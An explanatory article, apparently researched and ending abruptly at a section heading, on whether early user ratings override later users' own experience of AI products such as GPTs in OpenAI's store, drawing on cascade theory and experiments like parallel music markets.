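# Rating cascades in deployed AI systems: whether early user feedback overrides later independent judgement

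## What a rating cascade is, and which AI ratings other users can see

A rating cascade is a series of choices or ratings in which people follow earlier users' verdicts instead of their own experience. The idea comes from economics, where researchers have studied since the early 1990s how people learn by watching one another choose. It matters for AI because people now choose chatbots, models and add-ons partly by their star ratings, votes and install counts. If early ratings override later experience, a product can keep a good score long after many users have run into a serious fault.

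Suppose a new chatbot that summarises rental contracts gets five stars from each of its first three users. A fourth user asks it to summarise her lease, and the summary includes a notice period that isn't in the document. When she goes to rate the chatbot, the listing shows an average of 5.0 from three ratings. She could give it two stars because the summary was wrong. But she might reason that three people found it excellent, that every chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, and that she probably hit a rare failure in a good product, and so give it five.

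Her five-star rating looks the same as the other three. A fifth user sees 5.0 from four ratings and cannot learn from them that one of the four raters got a false notice period. If he is careful, he will discount her rating, since she may only have followed the others. But that leaves him in her position, with three ratings to weigh against his own experience. So the number of ratings grows without any new evidence behind it.

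### What the term means

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, reviewed thirty years of this theory, which three of the four helped to found. They define an information cascade as a situation in which one person, or several in a row, do best by choosing an action that does not depend on their own private information. A person's private information, or private signal, is the evidence they have from their own knowledge or use, which others cannot see. The false notice period is the fourth user's private signal. The three five-star ratings are prior ratings, meaning ratings, votes or counts that earlier users left and that later users can see when choosing or rating.

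Each person in a cascade weighs the evidence correctly and finds that other people's choices outweigh their own signal. This harms those who come later, because a choice that ignores the chooser's own evidence gives the next person nothing new to learn from. As one example of social learning, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused. The next patient in line can see that others refused but may not know why.

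Cascades are also fragile. People in one are close to indifferent between the two options, so a small amount of new public information can lead them to choose the other. In a rating system, a published test could therefore correct a wrong consensus, but a handful of fake reviews could also overturn an accurate one.

Whether a group settles on the right choice depends on what later users can observe. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, people can see both the choices and the private signals of those before them, so evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice. If people can see only the choices, their shared belief can become only so accurate, and the group may settle on the wrong one.

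A download count belongs to the second regime, since it records that people took the product but not how well it worked for them. A written review such as "it invented a notice period" shares the signal itself. Stars fall somewhere between, depending on what raters think they are rating. If the fourth user rates her session, her two stars pass her evidence on to everyone else. If she instead rates the chatbot as she judges it after reading the listing, she may give it five stars, and other users won't see that evidence. On this theory, asking users to rate the last answer should lose less information than asking them to rate the chatbot.

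A second gap between the theory and star ratings is that people in the model gain by matching their choice to the truth. This is also true of people choosing a chatbot, who waste time if they choose badly, but it is much less true of people rating one, who gain nothing from an accurate rating and may care more about being fair, being kind or closing the pop-up. Cascade theory therefore applies fairly directly to choosing AI products, but applies to rating them only if raters are trying to report the product's true quality.

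### Four things that look like a cascade

A chatbot's suspiciously steady 5.0 rating may not come from a cascade. At least four other processes produce the same pattern, and each needs a different fix.

Seeing a high average can raise a user's rating even when the user still takes their own experience into account. If the fourth user would have given two stars on a blank form but gives three after seeing the 5.0 average, the extra star is social influence bias, the change in a person's rating of the same thing caused by seeing prior ratings. An operator can measure this bias by showing randomly chosen users a high average, a low average or none for the same chatbot, and comparing their ratings. To detect a cascade, the operator also has to know how each session went. On a plot of stars against session quality, social influence bias from a high average raises the whole line, while a cascade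 flattens it because users who met errors give the same stars as users who did not.

Even a flat line leaves some doubt, because people may conform out of politeness or laziness, and an outsider rarely knows enough about their evidence to say whether ignoring it was rational. The broader term is herding, which here means any convergence on what others chose or said, rational or not. Economists use the word in several ways, and Bikhchandani and colleagues reserve "herd" for the case where everyone acts alike from some point on. A platform operator can usually show that users ignore their own experience, but showing that this is rational generally takes a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what each person knows.

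Ranking can amplify early ratings even if no user infers anything from them. A store that sorts by average stars will place the contract chatbot near the top based on three ratings. More people will then open and rate it, even if none of them noticed the stars. Two equally good chatbots can end up far apart in the ranking because one got its first ratings a day earlier. This is path dependence, in which different early events lead to different final results despite equal starting quality. Cascades also produce path dependence, so finding it does little to show whether a cascade occurred.

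An operator can test whether exposure or the star ratings explain a chatbot's lead by shuffling list positions at random while leaving the displayed stars unchanged. If exposure explains the lead, it will move to whichever chatbot is in the top position, because that chatbot gets more views, but the share of viewers who choose it will stay about the same. If people are inferring quality from the stars, that share will rise with the stars wherever the chatbot is listed. Some users take the top position as a recommendation, so the operator has to vary position and stars separately.

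Perhaps people who encounter errors leave without rating. If the fourth user does this, the average stays at 5.0 although nobody has influenced anybody. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who try and rate a product differ from those who do not. Comparing early with late ratings will not reveal it, but the operator can detect it by sending a rating request to a random sample of everyone who opened the chatbot, including those who left. The operator hides the existing score from this sample and from a comparison group of ordinary raters. If the sample's average is well below that of the ordinary raters, selection accounts for the gap, since neither group saw a score to copy. A judgement of this kind, given before the rater sees the product's name or other people's ratings, is a blind vote.

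A harmful cascade is hardest to distinguish from sound learning from others. If ten thousand people have each honestly reported on their own sessions and nearly all went well, a user who meets one error is right to call it bad luck and keep using the chatbot. Her choice ignores her private signal, just as it would in a cascade. The difference is whether the consensus rests on users' reports of their own sessions, and whether she still reports her error. If users keep reporting their own sessions, the score will drop when the chatbot gets worse, but in a harmful cascade it will not. An operator can check this by collecting blind votes from a fresh group of users and comparing them with the public score, ideally just after an update known to have broken something.

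### Which signals other users can see

A cascade that works by observation requires later users to see earlier feedback, so an audit can start by listing the feedback channels. For each channel, the auditor needs to know who sees the feedback and when, because a score can sway adoption if users see it before choosing a product, and can sway their own rating if they see it before giving one. It also helps to know whether the feedback moves products up a list and whether it changes the underlying model.

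Several of these channels show a popularity count, which is the number of downloads, installs, likes or stars. These counts measure use or interest rather than tested quality. They appear, for example, on model hubs, where developers publish models for others to download, and in registries of agent add-ons, which are packages of tools or instructions that give an AI agent new abilities.

| Feedback channel | Who sees it | When they see it | Effect on ranking | Effect on the model |
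|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down in a chat assistant | The company | Other users do not see it | No public ranking | Possible: the company may train on the conversation |
| Stars in phone app stores | Anyone who opens the listing | Before choosing and before rating | Usually one input among several | None directly; the developer may revise the app |
| Stars in OpenAI's GPT Store | Anyone who opens a GPT's public page, if a rating is available | Before choosing and before rating | Unknown | None documented; the builder may edit the GPT |
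| "Popular" category in ChatGPT's plugin directory | Anyone who browses the directory | Before choosing | The category itself promotes some plugins | None documented |
| Votes on chat-model leaderboards | Anyone can see the totals | Before choosing a model; voters usually judge unnamed answers | The votes produce the ranking | Indirect, if developers tune models to win votes |
| Likes and downloads on model hubs such as Hugging Face | Anyone who browses the hub | Before choosing and before liking | Usually yes, since visitors can sort by them | None directly |
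| Install counts for agent add-ons | People, and agents that search the registry | Before installing | Often yes | None; the add-on changes what the agent can do |

The entries for phone app stores, leaderboards, model hubs and add-on registries describe the usual design. Screens vary between operators and change often, so an auditor should check each cell against the live service, including what a new visitor sees before signing in.

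Leaderboards separate voting from choosing. A voter who compares two unnamed answers cannot copy other people's opinion of a model she cannot identify, but a company that later picks a model from the published ranking sees everyone's combined votes. Installing an add-on is both a choice and a vote, because it raises the install count before the user has tried the add-on.

Thumbs buttons are the clearest case of a signal that stays private. When a user clicks thumbs up or down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. Google explains in *What happens when you send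 feedback* that trained reviewers read feedback on Gemini Notebook and that the company uses it to improve the product. None of the three companies describes showing thumbs ratings to other users.

If the fourth user had clicked thumbs down in a chat window, she could not have started a cascade by observation or been drawn into one by the three people before her, because chat users don't see each other's ratings. Her click may still affect other people through training, by changing how the next version of the model behaves. That effect needs a separate audit, because later users would be responding to a different model rather than discounting their own experience. Private ratings are also subject to selection effects, since the people who rate may differ from those who don't.

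### Ratings in OpenAI's GPT Store

The GPT Store, a public catalogue of chatbots with visible stars, is the entry in the table closest to the opening example. It lists custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions, files and tools. OpenAI opened the store on 10 January 2024 with categories and leaderboards but no user ratings, according to its *GPT Release Notes*. It added ratings on 22 February and described them as feedback for builders and a signal for other users in the store, so it meant people to act on them. From that date, every GPT had an About page showing its rating and how many conversations people had held with it.

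VentureBeat reported at the time that users rated a GPT by opening the menu under its name, choosing "Send feedback" and picking one to five stars. They could also add a message that only the builder would see, while the stars counted towards a public average. In the contract example, other users would not have seen the fourth user's explanation of the false notice period, only an average that included the fourth user's stars, which can hide the error.

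The sources disagree on whether ordinary visitors saw these ratings. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the store as of 28 March 2024, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and says it had no system for displaying other users' ratings. OpenAI's notes are better evidence of what the company had built. But if most GPTs had too few ratings for the store to show any, Su and colleagues may have described most listings fairly accurately.

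A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum supports that reading. In an undated thread titled *GPT Reviews are here, but the implementation is not well thought out*, a user reported that several people had to rate a GPT before anything appeared in the store, and asked whether anyone knew how many. Withholding a product's ratings until a set number have come in is called delayed display. With a threshold above three, the fourth user in the example would have seen no average and would have had to rely on her own experience alone.

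The same user reported a second rule, that people could rate a GPT only after using it several times, and objected that someone who finds that a GPT does not work will not come back to rate it. If the report is accurate, this rule created a selection effect that would raise average ratings even if users did not influence each other. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

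The largest set of figures comes from *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tracked the GPT ecosystem for ten months. Its ratings data came from two independent directories, GPTStore.AI and GPTsHunter, because OpenAI's store did not publish a full list. In both directories, more than 80% of GPTs had no rating. Most of the rated ones averaged four stars or more, and most had fewer than ten ratings. With so few ratings, a single one can change the average considerably. One honest two-star rating would lower the contract chatbot's average from 5.0 to 4.25, while a five-star rating given in deference to earlier users would keep it at 5.0.

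A cascade would produce high averages from few ratings, but so would good products or a rule that keeps disappointed users from rating. The correlations that Zhang and colleagues report do not distinguish between these explanations. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, a GPT's conversation count correlated with its star rating at 0.56 and with its number of ratings at 0.62. They take this to suggest that popular GPTs receive higher ratings and more feedback. Star rating and number of ratings correlated at 0.96, which is suspiciously high. If the calculation counted the unrated majority of GPTs as zero on both measures, this correlation would mostly reflect whether a GPT had any ratings at all, and the 0.56 would have the same problem. Either way, the data are a snapshot and include no case of the same GPT shown to different people with different star ratings, which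 a test for influence would need.

OpenAI's store also ranked GPTs. By Zhang and colleagues' count, it listed only the top 16 in each of seven categories, so a listed GPT got a great deal of exposure. In *GPT Store Ranking Methodology*, a forum user asked how the ranking worked, noting that conversation counts alone did not seem to explain the order, and was told that the method was not public. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of a popular GPT's lead came from its star ratings and how much from its position.

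That question will soon be historical, because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* still lists "ratings if available" among the things a GPT's public page may show, but people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish new GPTs. The retirement covers every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, and existing GPTs stay usable until their retirement date. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for Enterprise workspaces, and 11 February 2027 for US government (FedRAMP) workspaces and those with an approved deferral.

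OpenAI is steering builders towards plugins, which bundle instructions with connections to outside services. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a directory with categories such as "Popular" and "New & Noteworthy", but it doesn't mention user stars or install counts, or explain how a plugin qualifies as "Popular". Star ratings at least let users report a bad experience. If "Popular" reflects installs or use, new users learn what other people chose but not how it worked out for them. Cascade theory predicts that learning stalls under this condition.

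The directory also has one signal that does not come from other users, an "OpenAI Verified" badge on some plugins that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness. Such outside evidence can break a cascade, provided the reviewers test for the faults that users would otherwise have to find. OpenAI cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. OpenAI runs the programme only with selected developers, so a user can infer very little from a missing badge.

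## Working out when other people's ratings outweigh a user's own experience

Two earlier choices can be enough to outweigh what a user has seen for herself. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), using a model simple enough to work by hand. Banerjee independently reached much the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). Both papers are about choices rather than ratings, so suppose users are now deciding whether to subscribe to the contract chatbot, and each first tries it on a sample lease.

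The chatbot is equally likely to be good or bad, and subscribing is worthwhile only if it is good. Each user's trial gives a private signal that is correct with probability p. Each user can see whether earlier users subscribed or declined, but not how their trials went. A user who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

### How two choices start a cascade

The first user has only her own trial to go on, so her choice reveals how it went. If the second user's trial went the same way, he makes the same choice. If it went the other way, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

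Now suppose the first two users both subscribed. The third user knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did. Together these outweigh one bad trial of her own, so she subscribes however her trial goes. The fourth user therefore learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the chatbot is good, a wrong cascade forms after two users when both decline. The first declines with probability 1−p. The second then declines if his trial also went badly (probability 1−p), or if it went well but the coin flip went against subscribing (probability p/2). These add up to (2−p)/2, so both decline with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. The same steps give p(1+p)/2 for a right cascade. Otherwise, with probability p(1−p), one user subscribes and one declines, and the third user decides as if he were the first.

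If trials are right 70% of the time, a wrong cascade has formed after two people in 19.5% of cases and a right one in 59.5%, with 21% undecided. After an undecided pair, the next pair faces the same odds, so the long-run share of wrong cascades is 0.195 divided by 0.79, or about 25%. After ten people, only 0.04% of cases are still undecided.

So new users would end up declining about a quarter of good chatbots. A user who relied on her trial alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps her a little. But most of the evidence goes unused. If eleven users pooled their trials and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 7.8% of the time, and adding more users would keep reducing the error.

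The size of the crowd is also misleading. After seeing two subscriptions, the third user should put the chance that the chatbot is good at 75% before counting her own trial, or 57% if that trial went badly. A user who sees a thousand subscriptions in a row should start from the same 75%, because the last 998 subscribers would have subscribed whatever their own trials showed. If a single published test contradicted the crowd, even one no more reliable than one user's trial, it would be enough to make the next user follow her own trial again.

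The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that undecided users flip a coin. If they followed their own trial instead, two matching choices would always reflect two matching trials, and the long-run chance of a wrong cascade would fall to (1−p)² divided by p² + (1−p)², or 15.5%. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) and *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) analyse cascades that begin this way, once one option leads by two choices. Banerjee also assumes that undecided people follow their own signal, in order to keep herding to a minimum. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows what real users do when they are torn between two AI products.

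Users' initial beliefs can matter more than the tie rule. Banerjee gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, where everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second diner's signal cancels out the first diner's, leaving only the slight initial preference for A, so she goes there too, and all 100 diners end up at A.

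The same thing can happen with votes. *Information cascades*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong (Johnicholas, 2009), describes a hypothetical site where 60% of posts are good and readers judge them correctly 80% of the time. If readers try to vote according to a post's true quality, after a single upvote the next reader will upvote the post whatever her own opinion, while a downward cascade starts only when downvotes lead by two. With these numbers, a bad post ends up in an upward cascade 24% of the time, and a good post in a downward one only 5% of the time. Visitors to an app store who expect most listed products to work are in a similar position, so undeserved praise should be more common there than undeserved neglect.

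### Whether voters have any reason to follow the crowd

Several readers of Johnicholas's post objected that no sensible voter would behave like this. One, gmweinberg, argued that considering other people's views makes sense only if a vote is a bet that pays off when it is correct. Another, jimrandomh, contrasted voters with people choosing a restaurant. Diners want a good dinner, so they have a reason to follow a well-informed crowd, but voters gain nothing by matching the right answer. Their votes are useful to others only if each voter reports their own signal.

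This is a good objection, and it is why the 1992 model fits subscribing to a chatbot better than rating one. But it shows only that raters have no reason to hide their experience, not that they report it. Someone who rates the chatbot rather than her own session may honestly include what she learned from other people's ratings.

Wanting to help others does not guarantee a frank report either. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025) models customers who buy only for their own benefit but write reviews to help later customers. Because every purchase produces a review that all later customers can learn from, a slightly disappointed reviewer may want the next person to try the product even if that person will probably be worse off. These reviewers do best by reporting very good and very bad experiences exactly and being vague about the ones in between. A user of the contract chatbot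 would then report an invented notice period but might give a clumsy summary a generous four stars. This result is theoretical, and most people filling in a pop-up are unlikely to be thinking that far ahead.

### What honest ratings add

Ratings left after use can show how well a product performed, which a subscription count cannot. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) studied customers who see earlier ratings, decide whether to buy and then review the product based on their satisfaction. The ratings affect who buys but not how well the product works for them. Each review therefore adds new evidence, so a cascade of the 1992 kind cannot form.

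These customers face a selection effect instead. People know some of their own tastes before they buy, so when a product's ratings are poor, only those keenest on that type of product will still buy it, and they tend to like it more than others would. If the contract chatbot gets a run of good reviews after a bad month, it may have improved, or its only remaining users may be lawyers who can spot its mistakes.

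Acemoglu and colleagues show that careful users who see every past review in order can work out what sort of person would have bought at each point and adjust for that. Under mild assumptions, they eventually learn the product's true quality. If they see only a summary, such as the share of reviews at each star level, they can still learn it, but under stricter assumptions.

Few people read ratings that carefully. Besbes and Scarsini found that customers who take the average rating as a measure of quality generally overestimate quality. Even a careful user needs to know how the platform selects what it shows. Zhao (2026) proves in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* that people can learn the truth when some choices are more visible than others, provided they know how much more visible, but that arbitrarily small mistakes about this can stop them. If the GPT Store did require several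 uses before a rating, as one forum user reported, visitors who didn't know about the rule could not have corrected for it.

How fast users learn depends on how differently people rate good and bad products. The exact measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one rating shifts the log odds towards the truth. Suppose 90% of users would give a thumbs-up to a good chatbot and 60% would give one to a bad chatbot. If the chatbot is bad, each rating shifts the log odds by 0.31 on average, and about 15 independent ratings will take a careful reader from even odds to 99 to 1 that it is bad.

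Figures from a real marketplace are similar. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased. This suggests that honest ratings can reveal ordinary differences in quality fairly quickly, but the result concerns sellers of goods, and nobody in this literature has made the same estimate for AI products.

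### Ratings stop when people stop trying the product

Honest ratings correct mistakes only while people keep using the product. If a cascade brings subscribers to a bad chatbot, they will find its faults and report them. But if a good chatbot happens to get a few bad ratings early on and people stop trying it, nobody is left to report that it works.

In Smirnov and Starkov's model, cascades can form only on not buying. They contrast this with Guarino, Harmgart and Huck's earlier finding that a cascade can form only on buying when people can see purchases but not refusals. Applied to AI products, these results imply that install counts are more likely to keep a bad add-on popular, while reviews are more likely to put users off a good one.

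A milder version of the second problem arises when a site shows the newest review first. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2024) point out in *Social Learning with Limited Attention* that a bad review puts people off buying, so it takes longer for a new review to replace it. Say that 80% of visitors try and review a chatbot when the top review is good, and 20% do when it is bad. A good review will stay on top for 1.25 visitors on average and a bad one for five. Even if half of all reviews are good, four visitors in five will see a bad one first.

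*Information Cascades with Informative Ratings* (Conlon, Healy and Yoon, 2016) reports a laboratory test of this asymmetry. Students at Ohio State University, in groups of eight or nine, took turns deciding whether to "buy" a jar of unknown type. Buying a good jar earned 20 points, buying a bad one lost 20, and passing earned nothing. Each student saw the earlier decisions and, privately, one ball drawn from the jar, which had a 5/9 chance of correctly indicating the jar's type.

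In some sessions, buyers also left automatic ratings. Each buyer's result included a random bonus or penalty of up to 30 points, so a rating matched the jar's true type with probability 4/7. The researchers chose these weak signals because theory predicts that such ratings can do harm. The ratings should break wrong buying cascades, but a few unlucky ones should also start wrong passing cascades that nobody can correct.

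Ratings shortened buying cascades from an average of 3.22 decisions to 2.24, but the predicted harm did not appear. When the jar was good, wrong passing cascades were rare, and ratings made no clear difference to their frequency. When the jar was bad, a smaller share of cascades were wrong with ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The students liked buying, and this outweighed the effects the theory predicted. Without ratings, buying cascades were nearly four times as common as passing ones, when the two should have been about equally common. With ratings, they were still 2.5 times as common. Conlon and colleagues estimate that the students behaved as if they thought a good jar was five to eight percentage points more likely than the evidence implied. The researchers suggest that the students may have found passing boring.

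If people are as curious about chatbots as these students were about jars, good chatbots should rarely stay overlooked, especially free ones. This is a guess based on an experiment with coloured balls and small stakes. The experiment also couldn't test whether people rate honestly, because the software generated every rating.

### Ratings that lean towards the displayed average

So far, raters have either ignored their own experience or reported it faithfully. A more realistic rater may do something in between. In the simplest form of social influence bias, each rating equals (1−w) times the user's own view plus w times the displayed average, where w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0.5, a user who would have given two stars on a blank form gives 3.5 stars after seeing an average of 5.0.

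An early error then fades slowly. If the average after n ratings is one star too high, the next rating will on average be w stars too high. Including that rating multiplies the error in the average by 1 − (1−w)/(n+1). Multiplying these factors together shows that the effect of an error in the first rating shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1−w). *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives the same exponent for a general class of processes in which each new event depends on the proportions so far.

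The table shows how much of a one-star error in the first rating remains in the average, in stars.

| Number of ratings | w = 0 (independent) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.17 |

At w = 0.5, it takes about 12,700 ratings to reduce the error as much as 100 independent ratings would. The error still fades slowly rather than becoming locked in, because the average always moves back towards the true value. But this difference may not matter much to a new product. Most of the rated GPTs that Zhang and colleagues counted had fewer than ten ratings, and after ten ratings a third of the first error would remain.

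Several inaccurate early ratings distort the average more than one does. If the contract chatbot deserves 3.5 stars but its first three users each give it five, its average after 100 ratings will be about 3.55 if people rate independently and 3.77 if w is 0.5. A store that sorts by average stars could then easily rank it above a slightly better rival.

The true value of w for AI products is unknown, but in other markets it is clearly above zero. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) found that a beer's second rating was half a standard deviation higher when its first was very high than when its first was very low. Some raters may instead counteract earlier ratings. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013) describes "compensating" users, who exaggerate their scores to move the average towards what they think the product deserves. Their w is negative, and early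 errors fade faster than they would with independent ratings.

The average returns to the truth only if the people who defer most are no more or less satisfied than everyone else. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) lets w, the weight a user gives to other people's ratings, vary from person to person. It shows that the average settles at the true mean minus a bias term, which is the covariance between w and users' own views divided by one minus the average w. If unhappy users defer more than happy ones, the covariance is negative and the average stays too high however many ratings come in.

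Suppose a chatbot works well for 80% of users, who would give it five stars, and makes a serious error for the other 20%, who would give it two. If everyone rated it only on their own experience, the average would be 4.4. But suppose the satisfied users give the displayed average a weight of 0.2 in their ratings, and the dissatisfied users give it 0.7 because they assume the error they saw was rare. The displayed average will then settle at 4.74 whatever the early ratings were, so an operator would not detect this permanent bias by checking whether early ratings predict later ones.

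### When early ratings decide the final average

Early ratings can have a permanent effect only if users respond non-linearly to the average. On a plot of the expected next rating against the displayed average, new ratings raise the average where the curve lies above the diagonal and lower it where the curve lies below. The average can therefore settle only where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below. A straight line with a slope below one crosses once, so the average can settle at only one value. A curve that bends enough can cross several times, and early ratings then affect where the average settles.

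Kontalexi and colleagues prove that several stable averages are possible only if people sometimes defer more to an average the further it is from their own view. Someone defers this way when they think, "Everyone else loves this, so my session must have been a fluke." One of the paper's figure captions reverses this condition, but its proof and simulation formula agree.

For example, suppose half of a chatbot's users would give it five stars and half would give it one, so the true mean is three. Users within two stars of the displayed average ignore it. Those further away give it a weight of 0.8 and their own experience a weight of 0.2. The final average then depends on the order in which users arrive. If the early average is above three, the admirers keep giving five while the critics shift their ratings towards the average, which settles at 4.33. If it is below three, the critics keep giving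 one while the admirers shift theirs, and the average settles at 1.67.

When Kontalexi and colleagues simulated populations with a true mean of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, two stable averages appeared only when many users' views lay near the extremes. Otherwise there was only one, which still differed from the true mean. An AI product that works very well for some tasks and fails at others might divide its users in this way, but nobody has shown that this makes them defer more to other people's ratings.

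Choices between rival products can lock in too. Franchini describes customers who each look at three earlier choices, picked at random, and follow the majority with a fixed probability. The two products end up with equal shares if that probability is below 5/6, but above 5/6 one takes a permanent lead, and chance early on can decide which one. At a probability of 0.9, the leading product ends up with about 85% of customers.

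Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, identify another route to lock-in, a sudden jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it overtakes its rival. Sorted lists could produce such a jump, since a chatbot that overtakes another by a single vote swaps places with it. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also note that in several experiments that let people influence one another, groups corrected themselves rather than locking in.

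Some evidence comes from AI agents, though it concerns which academic papers they choose to read rather than how anyone rates AI. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave randomly chosen papers a false head start of five selections. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then selected those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Each group had only ten agents, so the result shows a strong initial effect but not how long it lasts. In separate groups of 100 agents, where counts began at zero, a ten-point lead among the first ten agents was associated with a lead of only about three points among the rest, which looks more like fading than a lasting advantage.

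### Why experience says little about rare failures

Many users will eventually notice a wrong summary, but safety often depends on much rarer failures, such as an assistant sending a confidential lease to the wrong person. If one hypothetical assistant causes a harmful failure once in 1,000 uses and another once in 10,000, the chance that a user sees no failure in 50 uses is (1 − failure rate)^50, or 95.1% for the first assistant and 99.5% for the second.

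So although one assistant is ten times as dangerous, nearly everyone has the same experience with both. If a user starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either one, 50 uses without a failure should lower her estimate that she has the dangerous one from 50% to just 48.9%. Her private signal carries almost no information, so nearly any public evidence about safety ought to outweigh it. But other users' ratings mostly rest on equally uninformative signals.

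The few users who see a failure learn far more than those who don't. Seeing at least one failure in 50 uses is almost ten times as likely with the dangerous assistant, so a user who does should put the chance that she has it at 91%. About 51 other users would each have to report 50 uses without a failure to cancel out her report, but a star average gives her rating no more weight than any of theirs. If she also decides that she was unlucky and leaves five stars, the page loses its most informative rating.

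Even if all users rated honestly, the star average would not be a good measure of safety. Suppose users who see no failure give 4.5 stars on average, and those who see one give a single star. The dangerous assistant will average 4.33 and the safer one 4.48. A slightly better interface or more enthusiastic users could hide that difference. If users never learn that the lease went to the wrong person, the two averages will be the same.

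Asking users directly whether they had seen a harmful failure would work better. If every user answered honestly after 50 uses, an operator who knew the assistant was one of these two would need about 67 reports on average to identify the dangerous one with odds of 99 to 1. Those reports would cover about 3,400 uses, during which users would suffer about three harmful failures. The operator could instead run the same number of uses as a test before release, when a failure would not expose anyone's lease.

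## What experiments show about early votes

The more weight later users give early ratings, the more those ratings can mislead them. Researchers can rarely measure that weight from ordinary rating data, because a highly rated product may simply be good. Instead, they have randomly hidden popularity counts or added fake votes, then watched what later users did. The main experiments used songs, news comments and Reddit posts, not AI products. Early votes did affect later ones, but there was little sign that people ignored their own judgement.

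### Parallel music markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

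The experiment had two runs. In the first, every visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in each group that saw no counts.

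The results in the table come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. The gap is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, in percentage points. For the visitors who saw no counts, the researchers calculated the gap by splitting the group in two.

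| Run | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts visible | Gap, counts hidden | Gap, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Column sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 points is large. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another, although the listeners were alike and every song started from zero, a pattern called path dependence.

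Quality still affected how well songs did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality moved up and down the rankings most. If AI products behave similarly, early luck should do little for a terrible chatbot but could easily decide which of several decent ones ranks first.

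The sorted column appears to have made social influence much stronger, but the layout and the audience also changed between the two runs. The audience was 36% female in the first run and 74% in the second. The comparison within each run is more reliable, because the mix of visitors was the same on average whether or not they saw counts. A third run with 2,930 people, 63% of them aged 35 or over, gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to the younger audience of the first two.

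### What the download counts changed

Salganik and colleagues called the pattern "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" an information cascade. They did not claim a strict cascade, in which visitors would have downloaded popular songs whatever they thought of them. Visitors had to listen to a song before they could download it, so everyone who downloaded one had their own evidence about it.

Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts affected only which songs people played. In their model, the chance that someone plays a song depends on its title, position on the screen and download count. Once someone has played it, the chance that they download it depends only on the song. With one parameter fitted to each run, the model came close to the real results, giving an inequality of 0.52 in the sorted market, compared with 0.51 in the experiment.

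On this account, people chose what to try by its popularity, then judged it for themselves. Using the counts to choose was quite sensible, since visitors otherwise knew only the names of the song and the band, and so had very little private evidence to ignore.

The evidence that counts had no effect after listening is weaker than Krumme and colleagues suggest. They found almost no relationship between how often people played a song and how often those listeners downloaded it. But they tested this only on visitors who saw no counts, so the result cannot show whether seeing a high count makes a song sound better. The model's good fit shows that influence on which songs people play is enough to produce the overall pattern, but it does not rule out other influences.

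If install counts in an AI store only affect which chatbots people try, users who find that a chatbot has invented a notice period will still report it, and their ratings can correct the mistake. The ratings will be less useful if the counts also change how people judge what they find.

### Whether false popularity lasts

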